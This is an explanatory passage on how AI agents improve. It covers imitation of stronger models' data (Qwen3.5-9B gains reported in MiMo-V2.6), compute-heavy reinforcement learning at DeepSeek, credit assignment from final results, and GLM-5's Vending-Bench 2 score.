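In an experiment reported in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's developers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to imitate data from their much stronger model. The small model did no reinforcement learning, but its score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, rose from 32.0 to 44.6, and its score on AutomationBench, which tests office work, rose from 5.0% to 30.3%. If stronger models provide better examples to imitate, agents can improve quickly even when the method of assigning credit stays the same.

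More computing power also helps. DeepSeek's agents kept improving as their reinforcement learning continued, and training V4.1-Flash required millions of simulated computers running at once. Learning by giving every decision equal credit takes many repetitions, and DeepSeek had enough computing power to run them.

The rise in time horizons counts against the strongest prediction, that learning from final results would soon stall on longer tasks. But it doesn't show that models improved without learning which strategies worked, because giving every decision equal credit for the result can also reinforce a successful plan if the model tries it often enough.

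GLM-5 has even done a simplified version of the founder's job. In Vending-Bench 2, it ran a simulated vending machine business for a year and finished with $4,432, the best result among open models when its developers published it. That final balance is its score, and it measures how well the model used skills it already had. Patel asked what a founder learns from her ten years. Answering that for GLM-5 would require testing how much better it runs its next business.
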